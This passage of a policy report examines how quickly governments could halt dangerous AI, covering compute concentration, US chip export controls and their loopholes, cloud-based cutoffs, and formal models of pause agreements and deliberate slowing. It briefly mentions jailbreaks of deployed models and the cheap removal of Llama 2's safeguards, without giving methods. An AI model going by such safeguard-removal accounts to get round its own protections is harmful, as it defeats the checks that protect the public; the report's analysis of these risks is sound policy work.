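All these times to halt start after somebody has noticed a problem. Italy's ten days start from the leak, but most of its complaints against ChatGPT were unrelated to the leak. OpenAI had not adequately notified the people whose data it had collected, had no clear legal basis for training on that data, and did not check users' ages. All of that had been true since the launch in November 2022, so by the stricter count from launch, the halt took 120 days.

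The harms were also unusually easy to see. Users found the ChatGPT bug on their own screens, the Cruise crash happened on a city street, and people posted Grok's images on a public social network. It would be much harder to notice a model privately helping one person plan an attack.

Testing before release is the obvious answer, because if the tests find the danger, officials can act before the public has the model. That is better than any time to halt in the table. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reports that the June executive order is supposed to set up a voluntary process in which developers can share models with the government 30 days before launch.

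But tests can miss things. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own. The company cautioned that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It also used about 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards, and it still expects people to find new ways around them after release.

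## Whether concentrated computing power shortens enforcement

A halt that withdraws a model from customers leaves the developer's chips running. Some people think a government could control those chips too, because so few companies make them, own them or rent them out. US controls on chip sales to China are the best test of this so far. Orders to chip companies took effect immediately, but companies found ways around them within months, and officials usually took a year or more to close each gap. Concentration should help most with stopping a large new training run, and much less once a model exists.

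### From lithography machines to developers

One company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to etch the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses them to make nearly all the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC then joins each chip to fast memory, which comes mostly from three suppliers. Most finished chips go to a few large technology companies, which use some themselves and rent out the rest.

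| Stage | Main companies and latest share | What an order could stop | When developers would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced kind | Growth in chipmaking capacity | Years |
| Chip factories | TSMC, 72.5% of all contract chipmaking (second quarter of 2026) | Supply of new chips | Months |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, most of the supply | Supply of new chips | Months |
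| Chip design | Nvidia, over 66% of AI computing power in use (end of 2025) | Sales to particular buyers | Weeks to months |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% of AI computing power (end of 2025) | A customer's access to chips | Minutes to hours |
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, probably under half of AI computing power in use (end of 2025) | A particular model or training run | Hours |

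TSMC's percentage comes from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). It covers all kinds of chips, so it understates the company's share of AI chip manufacturing. The times in the last column are rough estimates.

The chip supply chain is most concentrated upstream, where an order would take longest to have an effect. If ASML stopped deliveries tomorrow, existing factories would keep producing chips, and if Nvidia stopped selling, its customers would still have the chips they had bought. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip from 2022. Epoch AI found that developers typically keep training frontier models with a leading chip design for about four years after its release.

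A sales ban therefore weakens a developer gradually. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, a company stuck with its present chips would see its share of the total fall to about a sixth of today's level in 20 months, the time the FAA spent on the 737 MAX directive. That would seriously hurt the company's ability to compete, but it could still use a dangerous model in the meantime.

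AI computing power is less concentrated among developers than among the owners of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half. The rest probably runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and systems that choose adverts and social media posts. A regulator who watched only the leading developers would miss most of the world's AI chips. The five largest chip owners are a better target because they hold more of the computing power. By Epoch AI's count, their share had risen from 63% in early 2024 to 71%.

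The location of AI computing power helps the US government in particular. Since 2022, 72% of it has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But Nvidia's position is less secure than TSMC's. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, doubled shipments of those chips between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. An order that covered only Nvidia would not apply to them.

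### Why chips are easier to control than models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. They argue that compute has four useful properties:

- It is detectable, because frontier training needs thousands of chips in a large building that draws a great deal of electricity.
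- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- Its supply chain is concentrated.

Algorithms, datasets and model weights are much harder to control than computing power, because once somebody publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. For example, the US government tried to restrict a method of encryption in the 1970s and failed.

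The R Street Institute criticised the June 2026 order against Anthropic, arguing that export controls work only on physical things that can be tracked with serial numbers and site visits. A model that people use over the internet can't be tracked this way. The chips that run it can, so supporters of compute controls would rather regulate those. But a chip can quickly switch from running a dangerous model to running a harmless one.

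*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out compute should act as intermediaries between governments and developers, somewhat as banks do when they check customers for money laundering. The cloud companies would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers say about their work, and cut off customers who break the rules.

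Heim and colleagues also assessed what cloud companies could already do, mostly from billing records and basic technical data:

| Task | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Recording who uses how much compute | Highly feasible |
| Recognising a large training run | Likely feasible |
| Checking which data or safety tests a customer used | Not possible without seeing the customer's code or data |
| Cutting off a customer's account | Highly feasible, and already common |
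| Cutting off one particular model | Not possible without seeing the customer's code or data |

The last two rows matter most for speed. A cloud company can remove a customer almost at once, but it can't pick out one dangerous model among everything the customer runs. An order to cut off Anthropic's accounts would take down every Claude model, including older ones that users could have fallen back on. It would also take away the computing power Anthropic needs to build a fix, such as the new classifier that ended the dispute over Fable. Heim and colleagues thought more precise control might become possible with some technical work.

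### Who would receive the order

It makes sense for a government seeking a quick halt to send the order to the developer first, because the developer can switch off one model and leave the rest alone. If the developer refuses, the government can turn to the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that, as of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still rented most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. This fallback partly answers the worry that the June order worked only because Anthropic obeyed.

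A developer would also struggle to replace the computing power it lost. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and no rival supplier keeps that much idle. By May 2026, rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, which suggests there was little spare capacity.

The fallback has several weaknesses because Anthropic has spread its work across Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and a data centre it rents from xAI, now part of SpaceX. Officials would need to reach all of them, and no single provider can see all of Anthropic's work. Heim and colleagues warn that developers could avoid scrutiny by splitting their work like this unless providers report to regulators in a standard form.

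Google, Meta and xAI also own many of the chips they use. In those cases, a cloud rule adds a legal duty but no independent company to enforce it. Even when the cloud company is separate from the developer, it may not be impartial. Amazon is both a supplier to Anthropic and one of its largest investors. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators should decide when to cut off a customer, and cloud companies should only carry out the decision.

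Some cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models as their own service. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI estimates that the extra computing power involved equals about 25% of OpenAI's total. OpenAI doesn't run those machines, so an order addressed to it alone might leave copies working at Microsoft. But unlike a cloud company that only rents out machines, Microsoft would know which models it was serving and could remove one.

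The larger gap is legal. Heim and colleagues built their scheme on President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked. The two shutdown bills in Congress haven't passed. Export law gives the US government strong powers over foreign customers, but nobody has shown that it lets officials order Amazon to cut off an American developer's access to American chips.

### Four years of chip controls

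The US government has a long record of giving orders to chip companies. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that the company immediately needed a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China. AMD received a similar notice. Both were "is informed" letters, the same kind of order that later took Anthropic's models offline. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, published a general rule on 7 October, six weeks after the letters, and the rule's limits on chips took effect on 21 October.

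BIS went from a private letter to a binding public rule in eight weeks, whereas every rule in the record of past disasters took at least six months. It could move quickly because it already had the legal power and didn't have to take comments first, and because a handful of companies sold nearly all the chips it wanted to control. This is good evidence that concentrated computing power shortens enforcement, but the eight weeks aren't measured from a disaster, and officials may have been preparing for months before the letter.

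Nvidia responded even faster. On 7 November 2022, 73 days after receiving its letter and 31 days after the rule was released, the company announced the A800 for Chinese customers. The rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with each other at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second but did arithmetic as fast as the A100 it replaced. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in 2023.

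BIS took almost a year to respond. The revised rule it published on 17 October 2023 no longer exempted chips for having slower connections. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October to comply immediately. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the same round of changes extended licence requirements for chipmaking equipment beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes.

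Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It had only about 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, which made it poor for training, but its larger, faster memory made it good for running models. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for chips it could no longer sell. On 14 July, 96 days after that notice, the company said officials had assured it that they would grant the licences. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further by moving certain chips for China to case-by-case review.

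Besides buying redesigned chips, a Chinese company could get around the rules by buying chips through a subsidiary abroad or renting them from somebody else's data centre. The table shows how long each loophole stayed open.

| Gap | Opened | Closed | Time open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, redesigned to fit the 2022 rule | 7 November 2022 | 23 October 2023 | Nearly 12 months |
| H20, designed to fit the 2023 rule | 17 November 2023 | 9 April 2025, then partly reopened in July | 17 months |
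| Chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | May 2025 | 31 May 2026 | About 12 months |
| Renting chips in foreign data centres | 21 October 2022 | 19 November 2026 | 49 months |

The H20's gap is counted from the date of the rule it was designed to satisfy, because Nvidia began selling it gradually.

The government created the subsidiary gap itself. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era rule on chip exports worldwide. Quartz (2026) reports that this left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia could buy advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell range, without a licence. A year later BIS said that they could not. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) traces the licence requirement to 17 November 2023, so in BIS's view it had applied all along. But a rule gives poor protection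 if buyers can reasonably think it has lapsed.

The clarification also said that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop their ongoing activities (BIS, 2026). Chip controls have mostly limited who can get new chips, and have rarely forced operators to shut down chips already in use.

### Renting chips abroad

The rental gap lasted longest. Sastry and colleagues listed cloud access as a way around the controls in February 2024, 33 months before the government closed the gap. The delay was partly due to doubt about whether remote use counts as an export, a question the Anthropic order also raised.

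BIS acted without waiting for Congress to settle that. Its rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Because the rule regulates the chip and what the data centre does with it, BIS doesn't have to call each remote session an export. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

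BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster reports that it took effect only three days later. (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a 90-day wait, which would mean February 2027.) As with the American rules that followed disasters, most of the delay came before officials had settled on a text. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so even a specialist agency may have to wait for other parts of government to decide.

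### Smuggling and substitutes

Companies can also break the rules. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the AI computing power in the country.

Whether this smuggling means the controls failed depends on their purpose. The 660,000 smuggled chips are about 3% of the world's stock, and China has remained far behind the United States. But they are also about as many as xAI had in total at the end of 2025. Controls that let through 3% of the world's chips can limit a country's AI industry and still leave enough for one frontier developer, if that developer could gather the smuggled chips in one place. A government trying to prevent a single disaster would care more that the chips could supply one developer than that they are a small share of the world's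 stock.

Controls further up the supply chain have worked better. Huawei, which can't have its chips made by TSMC, made about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Fast memory is especially scarce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

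Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting China off would encourage it to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would make chips less useful for governing AI. China seems to be building one, but slowly. The US government probably has several more years in which its orders would affect most of the world's best AI chips.

The record of chip export controls tests only part of the argument that concentrated computing power makes enforcement faster. Those controls restrict American companies' sales to foreign buyers, who have strong reasons to look for ways around them. A domestic order to stop a training run would apply to known companies in known buildings, and the companies could not easily move elsewhere. But when only a few companies matter, each has considerable influence over the government. Nvidia argued against the export controls for years, and officials loosened the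 restriction on its H20 chip within about three months.

### The same capability from fewer chips

Compute controls also weaken with time, because a given capability needs less and less computing power. Most estimates measure the price of running a model. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Its *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) gives a figure of about 13 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites Erol and colleagues, who found that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23 on another.

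Over a regulatory lag of 20 months, the cost of a fixed capability would fall about 7-fold at the slowest of these rates, about 70-fold at 13 times a year, and about 200-fold at 24.5 times a year. An attack that needed a rented cluster on the day of a disaster might need only a few machines by the time a rule arrived. But prices also reflect competition and cheaper hardware, so the number of chips a task needs probably falls more slowly than its price.

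The same trend extends to open-weight models that people can run at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several standard tests. Test scores may overstate small models' abilities, since developers can train for the tests, and such a model may be much worse than the frontier at long, difficult tasks. Even so, taking four years to close the largest gap in a chip control looks very slow compared with a one-year lag.

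Training can also take relatively little computing power. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had redesigned to fit the 2022 rule. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers brought in more than 300 times the computing power of those chips. DeepSeek's figure covers one finished training run and leaves out the experiments before it, so it understates the computing power a newcomer would need.

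Sastry and colleagues answered this before DeepSeek's model came out. They distinguish a fixed level of capability, which costs less to reach every year, from the frontier, which costs more as long as developers gain from using more compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a model is dangerous because its capabilities are ahead of everyone's defences, only the few companies at the frontier can build it, and a regulator can find them. If it is dangerous because it passes a fixed threshold, such as being able to help somebody make a biological weapon, the number of people who can build one keeps growing. The most specialised models may never have needed much compute, since AlphaFold 2 used about a hundredth as much as GPT-4.

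Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site as large as the largest in September 2024 would now have about a fifteenth of the capacity of the largest. A regulator who decided in 2024 to inspect every site of that size would have had one or two to visit then, and would have many more today.

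Even measuring computing power has become harder. Officials usually measure chips by their arithmetic speed, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips communicate. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much the same difference allowed the H20 chip to be sold legally for 17 months.

### Stopping a new training run

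Concentrated computing power helps enforcement most when the target is a large training run. Such a run needs tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, usually in one place, and its owner can't hide the building. Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, for example, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. Cloud companies can probably recognise a large run from the data they already keep. An order that took a day or two to issue would arrive before the run ended, and stopping the run wouldn't interrupt a service that anyone outside the company depended on.

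The government would still have to know that a training run was dangerous, and a data centre's owner can't tell that from the electricity the run uses. Officials would need test results from partly trained versions of the model, or a rule that made developers ask permission for runs above a certain size. Stopping a run also leaves the developer with the versions it has already saved, which may be capable enough to cause harm.

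A bigger problem is that large training runs account for less of the progress than they once did. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after the initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. In some of this later training, a model mostly attempts tasks and learns from the results, which could look much like ordinary use to a cloud company. A company ordered not to start a new large run could keep improving its existing model.

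Developers may also learn to spread one run over several smaller data centres, making it harder to spot. Because a developer could also move its work to a country with looser rules, Heim and colleagues consider wide international adoption essential. The same difficulty arises in checking any agreement between countries to slow down.

### Stopping a model that already exists

A finished model needs far less compute to run than it took to train, and Sastry and colleagues accept that chips are a weak way to control small-scale use. They conclude that rules on deployment alone can't prevent the worst harms, because nobody can reliably find every copy of a model, and someone could steal even an unpublished one. Some harms also don't depend on scale, since a model running on a few chips would need to design a dangerous virus only once. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. In 2023, researchers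 removed them from Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and $200.

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of a dangerous model needs 16 chips. A customer who rents 16,000 chips from a cloud company can run 1,000 copies at once, and the company can stop them all by closing one account. Somebody with 16 chips in an office can run only one copy, but an order to a cloud company cannot stop it. Concentrated compute is therefore a good defence against dangers that need many copies, such as a huge automated hacking campaign, but a poor one against dangers that need only a single good answer from the model.

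Models are using more compute while they work on a problem, which makes this defence somewhat stronger. If a model can find a serious software flaw only after running for thousands of chip-hours, an attacker has to rent or own many chips, and a cloud company has a chance to notice. But the price of computing is falling, so defenders have perhaps a year or two to repair their systems before the same attack becomes cheap.

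## Formal models of response time and deliberate slowing

A response comes too late if the danger becomes irreversible first, and neither past disasters nor test scores show how long that would take with frontier AI. Economists have built formal models of this problem. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the models can't predict dates, but they can show which quantities matter and in which direction. The models are also relevant to slowing AI development, an alternative to speeding up regulation.

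### A leader, a follower and a secret advance

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. One country leads by six months. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods:

*Follower's monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the gap to the leader*

When the leader stops, the gap narrows and the follower has less and less to copy. A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, and *r* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, then:

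*Catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + r) × ln(1 + r) ÷ r*

A follower that gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion (*r* = 4) takes twice the length of the lead to catch up, while one that gets almost nothing from diffusion takes only the length of the lead. In Gan's main example, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead. Gan took both figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 plan by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan then worked backwards from them to estimate that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

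Suppose both countries pause and the follower secretly starts again. The leader stays ahead only if it finds out and restarts soon enough:

*Time to detect + time to restart < follower's catch-up time*

The response window is the time a rival needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. This defines "too late" exactly, but the harm here is losing the lead to a rival, not injury to the public.

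### Why the agreement fails after month 18.9

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every 12 months. A follower that cheats later starts from the same capability but with more compute, so it catches up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two. The capability gap doesn't change during the pause, so a government that watched only the gap would miss this danger.

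Whether the agreement survives then depends on how much monitoring the two countries will pay for:

1. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully.
2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, both end up racing. Cheating stops paying once the chance of discovery reaches 32%.
3. Cooperating is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the assumed price, that buys inspections that take 18 months on average to find a secret programme.
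4. Inspections of that quality need 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of finding it, so the response window has to be at least that long.
5. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause.

This deterrence is weak, because at the 32% threshold a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even at the start, a government that wanted to keep that chance below 10% would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

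### What the date depends on

The figure of 18.9 months looks precise, but it moves a great deal when Gan changes the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months instead of no time | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
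| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never starts |
| The time available to catch a cheating leader shrinks too | 12.4 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan says the values placed on survival and strategic control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also only illustrative. The assumed fourfold annual growth in compute is somewhat faster than the recent growth of the world's stock, which roughly tripled in 2025. Slower growth would make the agreement last longer.

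The time needed to restart is the closest thing in the model to regulatory lag. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months, and a delay of more than about five months would rule the agreement out from the first day. The emergency drilling rule after Deepwater Horizon took six months, so a government in this position would have to act faster than that, as quickly as it could order a halt.

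The result also depends on what counts as winning. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first, because once the follower is ahead it has no one to copy, and its own research is slow. The clock therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it before its rival recovered.

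A very high risk of catastrophe can make the agreement harder to keep. In the scenario behind the model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather let a cheating follower win than restart the race, so nobody would believe its threat to restart. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more believable. With these risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

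### When slower adoption pays

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, leave out rivals and ask how quickly one society should adopt a risky technology. An industry should start using it only if:

*Extra output now > chance of a disaster now × chance that the industry can't switch back × lasting loss*

If every industry could switch back, the right-hand side would be zero and there would be no reason to wait, so the case for caution depends on irreversibility. Society also learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. In their example, the chance that it is dangerous starts at 20%, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without a disaster would cut that chance to about 8%.

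Their most surprising result is that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the potential damage grows faster too. Delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. The result holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is small, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

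Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. That is doubtful for AI because use can reveal dangers, as when Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak by trying the model. Acemoglu and Lensman also model the technology's use, so their work supports limits on deployment better than limits on training.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, let people learn both by waiting and by using the technology. They recommend a simple rule:

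*Scale of the technology at each date ≤ the current cap*

The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows, and can raise the cap as reassuring evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company chooses its own scale and pays no tax. The company gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so it is generally keener to expand. If it holds back anyway, holding back is also better for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case result whatever the company privately knows. With a finite number of possible scales, it is also the only rule with this property that a regulator would still want to follow later.

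But the proof assumes a regulator that revises the cap whenever it learns something. An agency with staff and test results might manage this, but a legislature that takes 20 months could not. The model also assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down. That assumption fits published weights, but it is too pessimistic for a model on a company's own servers, since the June order took one offline within hours. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be or who should set it, and they think AI may still be some way from needing one.

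### A ceiling and a deadline

A government might want to promise both that AI will stay reasonably safe and that safety won't cost it the lead. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when it could keep both promises. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe to roughly 1% a month, and the deadline lets each new capability arrive at most 12 months late. A necessary condition is:

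*Months of safety research needed ≤ months available*

Without new safety knowledge, the final model in the example would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a lab uses all its compute for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, which is the 18 months that development would take at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the safety limit and the delay limit.

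Growing compute helps here, although it shortens the response window in an agreement between countries. A lab that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety. In the example, learning first and developing later cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose all of the value of AI services in the first two years, and 13% of it over the full five years.

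Some of the benefit may not require slowing. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving compute from customers to safety research could cut the same 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. This result also depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

| Quantity | Effect if it is higher | Where the value used comes from |
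|---|---|---|
| Cost of monitoring | An agreement to pause ends sooner | Chosen for illustration |
| Share of the follower's progress from copying | A leader can pause for longer | Worked out from a forecasting group's guesses |
| Productivity of safety research | Safety takes less delay | Fitted to the same group's guesses |
| Chance that damage is irreversible | Adoption should be slower | Assumed to be one half |
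| Growth rate of the technology | Adoption should be slower if damage is large, faster if it is small | A 2023 forecast of AI's effect on growth |

The directions in the middle column follow from each model's assumptions, and some would probably hold in a more realistic model. The numerical values are much less reliable. Gan's papers also share many inputs, so their numbers don't independently confirm each other.

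### Proposals to slow development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, so the signatories were not asking for one immediately. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

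OpenAI had already briefly paused its model training by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to do so. Altman later said that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

The AI Futures Project turned the idea into four options for US regulation:

1. A temporary pause, during which companies use all their compute to serve outside customers.
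2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for building better models.
3. A ban on using new models for AI research until they are, say, nine months old.
4. A cap on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, such as 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

Publication is meant to stop companies from passing off ordinary research as safety work, because their competitors would get the results too. The group thinks the government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. That may be true of the inspections, but Congress hasn't even passed a bill to halt a dangerous model yet.

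The AI Futures Project likes the risk cap best in principle, but admits that 1% a month is enormously high. By comparison, the FAA allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group also warns that a government could abuse such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked, which is a serious worry after the June dispute with Anthropic.

A risk cap would slow companies most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because time is most valuable then. Gan finds it a disadvantage if a foreign rival keeps racing, so the best rule for one country depends on what the other does. In Gan's two-country model, a cap lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% but raises the total danger from 80% to 97%, because the rival catches up at the most dangerous stage. Minimum compute shares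 spread the delay more evenly and cut the total to 41%.

### Why companies don't slow down alone

In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello. By September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wanted AI to slow down too. According to Gan, the essay argues that slower progress could allow a year or two for safety research and testing.

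Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei and Altman both committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The commitments did not include a slower release schedule, and both companies have since released another flagship model at their usual pace.

Rosenbacke and colleagues explain why good intentions may change little. A company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and the world would be no safer if its competitors continued. Investors add to the pressure. By one estimate, Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the 11 months to August 2026, which it can't easily pay for if it pauses. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

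A national rule would solve this problem among American companies, because it would bind them all at once. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that, without such a rule, a company can take the smaller step of publishing on its own how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. They also point to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance. A similar trigger for AI would save officials from spending time arguing during a crisis.

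### If China keeps going

The usual objection to a national slowdown is that Chinese developers would catch up. Amodei accepts much of this objection. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that his September essay says democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that it calls the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. This is reasonable and matches how diffusion works in Gan's model, but the model can't be used to confirm it, because the 81% share for diffusion comes from the group's own estimates of the lead and the catch-up time. If China relied less on copying, it would catch up sooner.

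If those estimates are roughly right, the United States has some room to slow down alone. Gan calculates that the leader could stop for up to 12 months, or cut the share of its compute used for capability research from 50% to about 0.9%, without falling behind. Better protection against copying would give it more room. Halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which chip controls might do, would add 1.3 months.

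Staying ahead doesn't remove the danger from the rival's AI, though. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29% if the first country to finish can also make the other's AI safe. If it can't, the chance is still 94%. When both countries pause for 24 months, the chance is 7% if the first to finish can make the other's AI safe and 79% if it can't. Whether the first country can do this matters far more than the exact length of the pause.

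Rivals can sometimes verify each other's restraint. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Preparing early makes sense even if an agreement is unlikely. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement by 13 months, about twice as much as matched safety research does.
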